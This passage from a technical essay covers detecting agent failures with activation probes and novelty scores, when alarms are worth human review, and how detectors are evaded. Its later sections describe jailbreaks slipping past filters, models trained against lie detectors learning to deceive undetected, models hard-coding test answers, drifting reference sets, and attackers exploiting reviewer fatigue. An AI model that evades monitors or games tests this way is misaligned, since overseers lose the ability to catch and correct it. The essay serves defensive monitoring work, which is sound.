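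After one round, these probes predicted failure at least as well as a monitor of the agent's visible behaviour did at its best, which it reached two or three rounds later. The monitor used the length of the text, the probabilities of the agent's words and the number of earlier error messages. Adding this information to the probes did not improve them. There were exceptions to the early signal, such as one of the models on WebShop, for which the probe became informative only after the second round.

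Ruan and colleagues used the scores to stop runs that were likely to fail. They aimed to let 90% of successful runs finish, which is a false positive rate of 10% per run. In the best cases, this cut the amount of generated text by 60% on TextCraft and 55% on WebShop. An operator could send the flagged runs to a reviewer instead of stopping them.

A probe that predicts failure in the first round can't have detected a mistake the agent makes in the fifth. It may have learned which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent fails at 80% of attempts at hard tasks and 20% of attempts at easy ones, and attempts both equally often. A probe that detects only whether a task is hard would have an AUROC of 0.80 over all the runs. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC would be 0.5. Such a probe could help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but not when to interrupt an agent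 already working.

Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks it had not seen in training, so it could not score well by memorising which tasks are hard. It can still learn general signs of difficulty, such as a recipe that needs many ingredients. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would be a better test, and their data would allow this because it includes eight attempts at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task.

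One of the robot tests in *SAFE* largely removes the effect of task difficulty. On a real robot, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, so a detector can't predict the outcome just by recognising the task. No detector had an AUROC above 0.64 on unseen tasks, which is much worse than in simulation. Removing the effect of difficulty may explain the drop, but the researchers suggest instead that failures on these more varied tasks had less in common.

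### The effect of run length

Failed runs also tend to be longer. LIBERO stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue until time runs out, so a detector using only the number of steps could separate failures from successes perfectly without detecting anything that went wrong. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares scores at the length of the shortest run for each task.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured this effect in a language-model agent. Their agent, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. It usually failed by giving up and passing the customer to a human before the task was done, without any crash. They calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation over successful runs only, and scored each step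 by

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √D,

where D is the number of activations. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations, divided by √D so that ordinary steps score about 1. The score for a run is the highest z_t of any step.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance between activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Distance between embeddings of the text | 0.55 |
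| Another language model's estimate that the run failed | 0.43 |

When each run is given the score of its most unusual step, long runs tend to score higher because they have more chances to produce one. Naagarajan and Streif therefore fitted a line that predicts a run's score from the logarithm of its length, and subtracted that prediction from the score. This lowered the AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679, removing more than a third of the score's advantage over guessing. Length does not fully explain the score's performance, however. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in the airline tasks and slightly shorter in the retail tasks, but the novelty score had an AUROC of about 0.79 in both.

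The score was much weaker at detecting failures that left no visible trace. On runs in which no tool returned an error, the AUROC was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72). The agent also had an unusually low success rate, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs, so the reference set described a small minority of its behaviour.

Such a detector would still produce mostly false alarms in a more reliable agent. At a false positive rate of 10% per run, Naagarajan and Streif calculate a precision of 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% fail. Those figures imply a recall of about 63%. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that the score should be used to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

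Their study also directly compares novelty detection with failure prediction on a language-model agent, which is rare. A supervised probe on the agent's activations scored below the novelty distance. When the distance was combined with two other signals, using failure labels to choose the weights raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862. But these comparisons used a smaller collection of 165 runs, of which 21 succeeded, and a probe with 4,096 input activations can easily fit accidental patterns in so few runs. Ruan and colleagues had 800 runs per combination, but they compared their probes only with behavioural monitors, so it is unclear which method would perform better with more data.

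### When failure labels help

A novelty score needs no failure labels, but a probe is usually expected to do better on failures like those in its training data. The robot studies only partly support that expectation. On seen tasks, where a probe should have its greatest advantage, the results range from a near tie to a clear win for the probe. The probe's lead was often larger on unseen tasks.

A probe trained on failures can work on a new task because the task can go wrong in a familiar way. *SAFE* plotted one model's activations and found that failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region. Whatever the task, that model usually failed by making unstable movements that took the robot's arm out of the camera's view, so a probe that had learned to recognise this failure could detect it on a new task. The results on unseen tasks therefore show that probes can generalise to new tasks,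 but not that they would catch a new kind of failure.

None of these robot studies tested the probe on a kind of failure left out of its training. The closest test was Mahato and Ren's switch from covered to shifted images, which lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.97 to 0.69. Feng and colleagues did leave out whole types of failure in their chatbot tests, and training on the remaining types helped greatly with some of the omitted types and hardly at all with others.

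Seligmann and colleagues fit their detector without using any failures, as do Naagarajan and Streif. The distances in the other three robot comparisons do use failures, so nobody yet knows how well a pure novelty score would have done there. Even a pure score needs examples of acceptable work, which someone has to identify. Some mistakes in identifying them may do little harm, since Naagarajan and Streif report that their score remained useful when about 30% of the runs in the reference set were unnoticed failures.

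Researchers also tend to use labelled failures when they choose a detector's settings. Naagarajan and Streif read activations from the final layer, which performed best in their comparison of layers, and *SAFE* tuned its distances on labelled runs from seen tasks. An operator with no recorded failures will probably get somewhat worse results.

An operator with a new agent will almost certainly have to start with a novelty score. As reviewers check its alarms, they will label some failures, which can then be used to train a probe. But these failures will all have looked unfamiliar, so a probe trained only on them may learn little about mistakes in routine work. Reviewing a few randomly chosen runs as well would provide some examples of those mistakes.

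## Deciding whether an alarm is worth a reviewer's time

An alarm is worth a review if the errors that the reviewer would prevent cost more, on average, than the review. Let q be the chance that the pending step is wrong, c_w the cost of letting an error through and c_l the cost of the reviewer's labour. If the reviewer is always right, acting without a review costs q × c_w on average and escalating costs c_l. The system should therefore escalate when

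q > c_l / c_w.

If an error costs $500 and a review costs $10, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2%. *Act or Escalate?* gives the same rule in terms of the agent's chance of being right, which has to be below 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of a review and c_w is the cost of an error. In this example, that threshold is 98%.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer catches only a share r of the errors, a review prevents a loss of r × q × c_w on average, and the rule becomes

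q > c_l / (r × c_w).

A reviewer who catches half of all errors raises the limit from 2% to 4%. Reviewers may also reject correct steps. If they reject a share f of them, at a cost of c_f each, the limit is

q > (c_l + f × c_f) / (r × c_w + f × c_f).

With r at 50%, f at 10% and c_f at $50, the break-even precision is about 6%. If an agent keeps meeting new kinds of harmless task, the precision of its alarms can fall to around 4%, as in the earlier example. Reviewing those alarms would be worth the cost with a perfect reviewer, but not with this one.

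The rule applies to each additional alarm, so an acceptable average error rate doesn't show that the threshold is right. Suppose 100 steps score above a threshold of 100, and ten of them are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 90 adds 400 alarms but only two more errors. The error rate over all 500 alarms is 2.4%, which still looks acceptable, but the operator spends $4,000 on the extra reviews to prevent $1,000 of damage.

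### From a novelty score to a decision

A novelty score can't replace q, because a step that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to be wrong. The score also doesn't depend on how much harm an error would do, so a false report about a backup may score no higher than one about groceries.

An operator can convert scores into probabilities of error by having people check a random sample of steps in each range of scores, including those too low to raise an alarm. If they find errors in 0.5% of steps that score below 80, 1% of those between 80 and 100 and 4% of those above 100, only the last group is worth reviewing at the costs above. Precise estimates require checking many steps. For example, four errors in 200 steps give an estimated rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%. The operator also needs recorded failures, and a new kind of failure may not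 follow the old rates.

The cost of an error is often easier to judge than its probability, q. If a review costs $10 and the reviewer is perfect, reviewing is worthwhile when q is above 20% for a $50 error, or above 0.02% for a $50,000 error. A payment to a new supplier may therefore be worth reviewing even if it looks very familiar, and a very strange draft may not be if the user will read it anyway. Whether people can reverse an action is a rough guide to how much an error would cost.

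Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that sorts actions in this way. The coding agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because developers can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. On 10,000 real actions, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second check, which reasons only about the flagged actions, cut this to 0.4%, but the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of 52.

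Neither check is a novelty detector, but a novelty detector could serve as the first. It takes little compute to run, and its false alarms matter less if a language model sorts through them before a person does. But the second check would then have to recognise the failure, and it might miss one that nobody foresaw.

### Novelty and risk in ThriftyDAgger

Robotics researchers had already combined novelty with an estimate of risk. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, trained robots from human demonstrations and had them hand control to a person when a situation was too novel or too risky. To measure novelty, they trained several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and calculated how much the policies' chosen movements varied. This detector therefore used disagreement between outputs, not distances between activations. Their measure of risk was

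risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task after taking action a in situation s, with later successes counting for less.

Either high novelty or high estimated risk was enough to call a person. Novelty alone would miss failures in familiar situations that demand precision. The risk estimate is unreliable in situations unlike those it was trained on, so novelty is needed there. The operator chose what share of steps each signal should hand over, here 1%, and the software set each threshold at the value that 1% of past steps had exceeded. Novelty triggered a handover on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so an operator who uses two signals should expect handovers on roughly twice the chosen share of steps.

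In the main simulated test, the robot had to thread a ring over a cylinder. After training, it succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when the researchers removed either the risk signal or the novelty signal. When it could ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 without the risk signal and 12 without the novelty signal. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With Hoque and colleagues' method, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 with the next best method, and interrupted the person less often.

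This is good evidence for using both signals, but the people in these tests took over the controls and did the difficult part themselves, while a reviewer who only has to click "approve" can do so without looking at the decision.

### Letting the model decide

An agent could instead apply the cost rule itself, without a separate detector. *Act or Escalate?* tested this with eight language models, which predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple rule that applied to the case. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

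The models differed widely in how much accuracy they required before acting without review. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B had a fitted threshold above 100%, so it tended to escalate even when the accuracy was very high. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The models also tended to overestimate their own accuracy. If an agent is meant to act only when it has at least a 98% chance of being right, overestimating that chance by 1.5 percentage points lets it act when the true chance is 96.5%, which allows an error rate of 3.5% instead of 2%.

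The researchers then told the models that an error cost four times as much as escalating, so they should have escalated whenever accuracy was below 75%. This barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which made the right choice in 64% of cases instead of 62%. Also letting it reason at length raised the figure to 79%. Training it on worked examples of the cost calculation raised it to nearly 100%, even on a task left out of the training. But when the prompt did not state the accuracy, the trained model made up a figure, and at this cost ratio it was right in only 48–68% of cases. The difficulty is therefore in estimating q, since the arithmetic is easy to teach.

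### When intervening would help

A correct estimate of q is not enough, because r also varies between steps. Suppose two tasks each have an 80% chance of failing. In one, the agent is about to email the wrong customer, and a reviewer can correct the address. In the other, the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file it needs. If the aim is to save the task, only the first is worth a reviewer's time.

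In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They replayed each run up to a chosen point and tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to a planning program, and quitting. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. These two groups were mixed together across the range of failure scores, so no threshold on the score could separate them.

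Calibration means adjusting a score so that, for example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of failure do fail. Calibration normally leaves the cases in the same order, so it can't separate these groups either. In one test, Zhang and colleagues cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the resulting decisions were no better.

The monitor did much better when it learned to predict the value of handing over instead of predicting failure. Its inputs and the kind of model stayed the same. The average loss compared with the best available option fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over whenever the monitor handed over.

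| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |
| Hand over when failure is likely | 48% | 37% |
| Hand over when it is likely to help | 35% | 45% |

The benefit was small on two sets of questions where the available help was weak, and the helper was always software. An operator can't easily replay the same moment with and without a human reviewer, but could record whether each review changed the outcome and, for comparison, let a few random alarms on low-stakes steps pass without review.

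Interrupting an agent can also do harm. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a second language model interrupted the agent when it predicted failure, which sometimes disrupted work that was going well. Even perfect predictions would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), on coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. For a novelty detector, that means counting the errors reviewers correct, which could be far fewer than the errors the detector flags.

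Danesh and colleagues' benchmark of 19 simulated environments, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), also scores the result of asking for help. On each step where the expert acts, the agent's reward is

R − α × R̄,

where R is the environment's ordinary reward, R̄ is roughly what the expert earns per step, and α is the price of help, from 0 to 1. At a price of 1, an agent that always leaves everything to the expert earns about nothing. The benchmark combines the results at several prices into one score.

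Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods. None came first in more than three environments, and novelty detection often lost to simpler rules. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most environments, but replacing the rules with policies trained under those conditions brought large gains in ten. Better tuning of a single threshold is therefore unlikely to make up for a poor signal. The ranking may not carry over to human reviewers, because the experts in these tests were trained policies or scripted programs that never tired, and each request to them carried the same penalty.

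### How well people review agents' actions

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time can miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

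If an error costs $500, a review costs $10, and reviewers catch 17% of errors, an alarm is worth reviewing only when q is at least 12%. If reviewers catch only 5% of errors, q must be at least 40%, and few alarms from today's novelty detectors would meet that threshold.

The classifier that checks Claude Code's actions blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in that result, since in August 2026 it made the classifier the default on several subscription plans, in place of asking the user each time. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so an engineer guarding a production database would probably do better. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for individual permissions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but people seem to read plans more carefully than permission requests.

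In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general tests that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. An alarm might prompt people to look harder, but the study did not test one.

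Supervision can also work. In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when supervising an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. They focused on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

If reviewers tire, sending them more alarms can let more errors through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer whose reliability is 100% for the first 50 reviews, then falls by 2 percentage points with each review to a minimum of 20%. Escalating 72% of 125 deliberately difficult agent actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating all 125 let 39% through. This increase follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows only what could happen. In the same kind of simulation, an attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding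 one malicious action among many harmless ones. A novelty detector would be vulnerable to this attack if the attacker could produce many unusual but harmless actions.

Operators can measure r for their own reviewers by occasionally inserting a step they know is bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests giving reviewers who miss these test cases a break, a different task or retraining. It also treats falling review times with an unchanged approval rate as a sign of waning attention.

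### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who sees only "distance 120, threshold 90" learns that something is unusual but not what. Seeing the pending action may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

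More explanation doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants could read a full log of the agent's steps, but they found it long and repetitive. One accepted the log's count of three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed two. The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

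For the false grocery report, the most useful evidence would be the tool's error message next to the agent's claim of success. A nearest-neighbour detector could help find this evidence because it can retrieve the accepted steps closest to the flagged one. The reviewer would see that the tool returned a success message in all the accepted steps and an error in the flagged one. With a Mahalanobis distance, the operator would have to run a separate search for similar steps. None of these studies tested such a display, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results are a reason to measure whether it improves decisions before relying on it.

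### What happens after the verdict

When reviewers approve a step, an operator can add it to the reference set. In the chatbot tests, adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations removed most of the false alarms on other Swahili conversations.

*AdaptiveGuard* updates in the opposite direction. When a prompt's Mahalanobis distance is too large, the system treats it as a new kind of attack and trains its guard model to block it. In tests with ten kinds of attack, the guard typically needed two updates to reach its best blocking rate on other prompts of the same kind, and its performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed. But the updates used only the 992 attacks, out of 1,050, that the detector had correctly flagged, with no false alarms and no human review. In real use, the same procedure could train the guard to block harmless customers who write in an unusual way, unless someone checks each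 alarm first.

Mistaken approvals are more dangerous, because they add bad steps to the reference set, and similar errors may then look normal and never reach a reviewer again. In the earlier table of 1,000 steps, the detector flagged 12 bad steps and 49 acceptable ones. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would approve about ten of the bad steps. If the reviewer also approves all the acceptable ones, about 17% of the additions to the reference set will be bad, compared with 2% of all the agent's steps.

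People also approve more than they need to. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let it run practically any code. Anthropic's classifier also sometimes mistakes a user's approval of one action for consent to a similar one.

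The operator can therefore let an approved step go ahead without immediately adding it to the reference set. Suppose a mistaken addition would let the same $500 error through 20 more times, costing $10,000 in total. By the cost rule, a second $10 review by someone who is always right is worthwhile if the chance that the first approval was wrong exceeds 0.1%. Even if the second reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, this threshold is still below 1%. The operator should also record who approved each addition and when, so they can remove the vector and check similar steps if the approval turns out to be wrong.

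## Inputs and models that come to look familiar to the detector

A novelty detector can only catch failures that look unfamiliar. Hostile inputs often do if the attacker didn't try to evade the detector, but inputs designed to evade it may not. A model can also come to look familiar without an attacker, because of how its developers train it or update the reference set.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

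Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a prompt filter using only harmless examples, about 40,000 prompts from public collections. They turned each prompt into vectors with three sentence encoders, models that represent a text's meaning as numbers, so the filter doesn't use the activations of the chatbot it protects. For each encoder, the filter takes four measurements of where a new prompt lies relative to its neighbours, such as whether it falls within the usual distance of any safe prompt. It then fits a distribution to the resulting 12 numbers and flags improbable combinations.

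On six collections of toxic and hateful text, one version of the filter caught 95% of the bad texts at false positive rates of 3–21% per text. Harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model do what it would normally refuse) were harder to detect. The table gives the false positive rate per prompt when each detector catches 95% of the hostile prompts. PolyGuard is a guard model trained on harmful examples.

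| Hostile prompts | *Trust The Typical* | PolyGuard | Gaussian mixture on one encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 15.8% | 66.5% | 99.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 53.6% | 72.0% | 96.3% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 59.0% | 78.0% | 100% |
| HarmBench | 67.0% | 64.5% | 99.0% |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% | 99.7% |

Only some detectors identify hostile prompts as novel. On AdvBench, seven of the nine standard novelty detectors in the comparison had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate hostile prompts as less novel than safe ones. The filter's own results may be somewhat inflated, because the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the reference set and the filter could partly be recognising their style. Two of its four measurements also depend on which other prompts are in the test batch, so an operator who checks prompts one at a time might get different results.

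Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use malicious examples as well as normal ones, and read the protected model's own activations while it writes. They fit one Gaussian to activations from 8,000 harmless instructions and another to activations from 10,000 malicious ones. The score is

d²(harmless) − d²(malicious),

averaged over eight layers and the most recent tokens. If it stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, the system pauses and a language model judges the text so far. Averaged over 12 kinds of attack, the success rate on four open models was 52–75% without a defence and 2–10% with this one. Qwen3Guard, a trained guard model, held it to 7–9%.

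Without the language model judge, the defence raised the false alarm rate on harmless prompts by about 18 percentage points, compared with 1 point with it. Liu and colleagues also found that the activations often looked harmless at the end of a jailbreak prompt and moved towards the malicious group only as the model wrote its answer. Most attacks triggered the judge after 18 to 33 tokens. An agent's monitor should therefore score a step after the model has drafted its action, not just after it has read the request.

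### What a distance threshold accepts

A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance accepts every vector in a region around the reference mean, but the developers have checked only the few thousand vectors in the reference set. Calibration limits how often normal steps fall outside the region, not how many bad steps fall inside it, and nobody has shown for any agent that the region contains no harmful behaviour. Nearest-neighbour detectors have the same problem, because they accept every vector close enough to the stored ones.

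A detector with high recall in a test can still miss every attack from a particular attacker, because recall is an average over the attacks in that test. If a detector catches 950 of 1,000 attacks, its recall is 95% overall but zero against someone who uses only the other 50. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) reports tests in which attacks evaded detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including two designed to resist such attacks.

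Even without an adversary, a detector can't learn from normal data alone to catch every possible kind of failure. Suppose normal steps have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all the failures fall in one tenth of that range. A detector designed to flag that tenth would have an AUROC of 0.95. Any detector designed without knowing which tenth it is will average exactly 0.5 over the ten possibilities, however many normal steps are recorded, because failures spread over all ten tenths look just like normal steps.

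Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove more general results of this kind. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every distribution of foreign data under consideration. No algorithm can do this if familiar and foreign data may overlap in any way, and it is sometimes impossible even without overlap. Detection can be learnable under narrower conditions, for example when foreign images clearly differ in both content and style. The theorems rule out a detector that works everywhere, but they don't show that a particular detector will miss a particular failure.

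### Training that rewards looking ordinary

Suppose developers train an agent to maximise

reward − λ × novelty score.

The agent can raise this total by behaving more normally or by doing the same bad things in a way that produces more ordinary activations. The formula rewards both equally, so training may favour whichever is easier to learn.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested something similar with a supervised lie detector that reads activations. They used 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, and simulated human raters who gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these preferences, using either answers it generated itself or fixed pairs.

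| Training | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Model's own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

A model that could experiment became honest when the detector caught nearly all lies, and overwhelmingly deceptive when it caught fewer than about 70% of them. When the detector caught around 70%, a strong enough penalty for moving away from an honest starting model pushed lying towards zero. The detector always scored answers using the original model's activations, so the trained model escaped it by wording its lies differently, not by changing its own internal workings.

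Cundy and Gleave built an incentive to lie into their setup, so their percentages don't predict how often this would happen elsewhere. But *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports evasion in a more realistic setting, where models learned to cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests. When the researchers trained against a deception detector, some models stayed honest and others learned to deceive without setting it off. Both studies used supervised detectors. A novelty score could be just as vulnerable, because the region around the reference set is an obvious target for training.

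Developers can create the same pressure without putting the detector's score in the training objective. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and cheats on 100 of them, and the detector flags 60 of the cheats and nothing else. If the developers train the next version on the 940 unflagged runs, the share of cheating in the training data falls from 10% to about 4%. But the detector scored all 40 remaining cheats as ordinary, so the next version may cheat less often and almost never get caught. Choosing the model version that raises the fewest alarms has a similar effect.

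### Bad cases in the reference set

Bad steps that get into the reference set widen what counts as normal. Adding 20 conversations made most harmless Swahili look familiar, so 20 unnoticed false reports about tools could make later false reports look familiar too, if the reports are similar enough to one another.

Reviewers can let such steps in by mistake, but a detector that updates itself can also do so without a reviewer. Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector accepts any step within a distance of 1 from a stored step, then stores the new step too. If an agent's behaviour shifts by 0.9 each week, the detector never raises an alarm, and after ten weeks the behaviour could be at a distance of 9 from anything a person has approved.

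Ganguly and colleagues tested their filter with a reference set that contained a lot of toxic text. The "normal" examples were chatbot answers that people had preferred, and the filter had to pick out the answers they had rejected. The filter and the other methods all had AUROCs of about 0.5, little better than guessing. But the preferred and rejected answers sometimes differed by a single word, so the toxic text in the reference set was not the only difficulty. With a clean reference set, the filter had an AUROC of 0.98 on an attack that disguises harmful requests as innocent questions.

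A contaminated reference set can still be useful, as Naagarajan and Streif found with their customer-service agent. The effect probably depends on how closely the mistakes in the set resemble later failures. Operators can check for this by keeping a file of steps that reviewers have rejected and testing after every update that those steps still raise an alarm. Comparing new steps with a frozen copy of the original reference set would reveal gradual shifts.

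### Guarantees from image research

Some image detectors have certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that covers every small change to a given input. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses a classifier's confidence as a measure of familiarity and proves an upper limit on it. The method lets each pixel vary within a small range and calculates, layer by layer, a range for every value the network computes. For example, if a unit computes 2x − 3y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. Training then lowers the limit on confidence for a large collection of unfamiliar images.

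One of their classifiers had learned ten kinds of object, none of them a chimpanzee. For one chimpanzee photograph, they proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not raise the classifier's confidence in any class to 22.7%. With ten classes, confidence in the top class is always at least 10%. But the method needs fairly shallow networks. The versions that Meinke and colleagues retrained were about 87% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 95% for a standard network.

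Meinke and colleagues avoided this loss by combining an ordinary classifier with a small certified network that estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. With K classes, the combined confidence is at most

((K − 1)/K) × q + 1/K.

If K is 10 and the certified network guarantees that q stays below 0.2 for every small change to an image, the confidence stays below 0.28, whatever the ordinary classifier outputs. The table gives AUROCs when each pixel of the unfamiliar images can change by up to 0.01.

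| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Standard, unaltered | Standard, altered | Certified, unaltered | Certified, guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | House numbers | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 100 kinds of object | House numbers | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 9 types of animal | Aircraft | 0.93 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The guarantees are far better than none, but they are weak. An operator also has to choose a threshold, and Meinke and colleagues report that no method at the time, including theirs, could guarantee a useful limit on the share of altered images that would pass it.

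*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) extended certificates to any classifier by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of an image. If the average confidence is 60%, it can't exceed about 80% after any change to the image whose total size is less than a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. The certificate covers the averaged classifier, not the original one. It takes a lot of computing, and in practice it is probabilistic because it relies on a finite number of noisy copies.

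These certificates would do little for the operator of an office agent. They cover small changes to the pixels of images already known to be unfamiliar, while changing a single word can turn a harmless command into a destructive one. They also don't show that everything the detector accepts is safe. A similar proof for an agent would have to define which texts are close to one another and which actions are harmful.

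### Signals that training has not touched

A simpler protection is to keep at least one detector out of training. Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used in training. Developers must also avoid using the held-out detector to filter training data or choose between models. Meinke and colleagues follow a similar rule for images. They freeze the certified network before training the classifier, and they fix the setting that balances familiar against unfamiliar images, because training would change it in a way that cancels the guarantee.

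Operators can also add signals that do not depend on the same activations. If two monitors each miss half of all failures, only a quarter escape both when their misses are unrelated, but the second monitor adds nothing if it misses the same failures as the first. A second distance score computed from the same activations may help little, since Johnston and colleagues found that such scores were almost perfectly correlated. In the grocery case, ordinary software could compare the tool's error code with the agent's claim of success without using the activations.

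Liu and colleagues' tests show that signals can have different weaknesses. Llama Guard 3, a guard model that reads prompts, had no effect on attacks written in cipher. The activation-based system made these attacks less successful, because the model had to work out their meaning to answer. By default, the protected model also acted as the judge, so something that misled the model could also mislead the judge. When the researchers used a separate guard that they had trained on examples of cipher attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from 10–19% to 4–10%.

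*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes a related result in which combining activation probes with separate classifiers reduced both costs and errors. A judge that reviews only the cases the detector flags can remove false alarms, but it can't catch failures the detector missed. To catch those, the second signal must be able to raise an alarm by itself.

### Reviewing decisions that raised no alarm

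Checking flagged decisions doesn't reveal the failures the detector missed, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged decisions. If they find no failures in 300, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate among unflagged decisions is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3/n for n reviews with no failures, so 3,000 such reviews would lower it to 0.1%. If reviewers find one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

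Even if fewer than 1% of unflagged decisions are bad, the detector may have missed most of the failures. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and the detector flags 100, of which 20 are bad. Up to 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 decisions, could also be bad, so the detector's recall could be between 17% and 100%. If reviewers checked 3,000 unflagged decisions and found no failures, at most about ten failures would remain, and recall would be at least about 67%.

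The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, 300 reviews with no reported failures show the failure rate is below about 2%. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the upper limit is about 7%. The result also applies only to the period the sample came from, and someone could send the agent a new kind of hostile input the following week.

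Random review is especially poor at catching rare, severe failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 decisions has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 reviews that find no failure, or $3 million at $10 each. If such a failure does $1 million of damage, its average cost is $10 per decision, twice that of a $500 error that occurs in 1% of decisions.

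Operators can partly make up for this by sampling more heavily where mistakes would do the most damage. If 200 of an agent's 100,000 unflagged decisions last month deleted files, a random sample of 300 decisions would probably include at most one of them. Reviewing all 200 instead would take less work.
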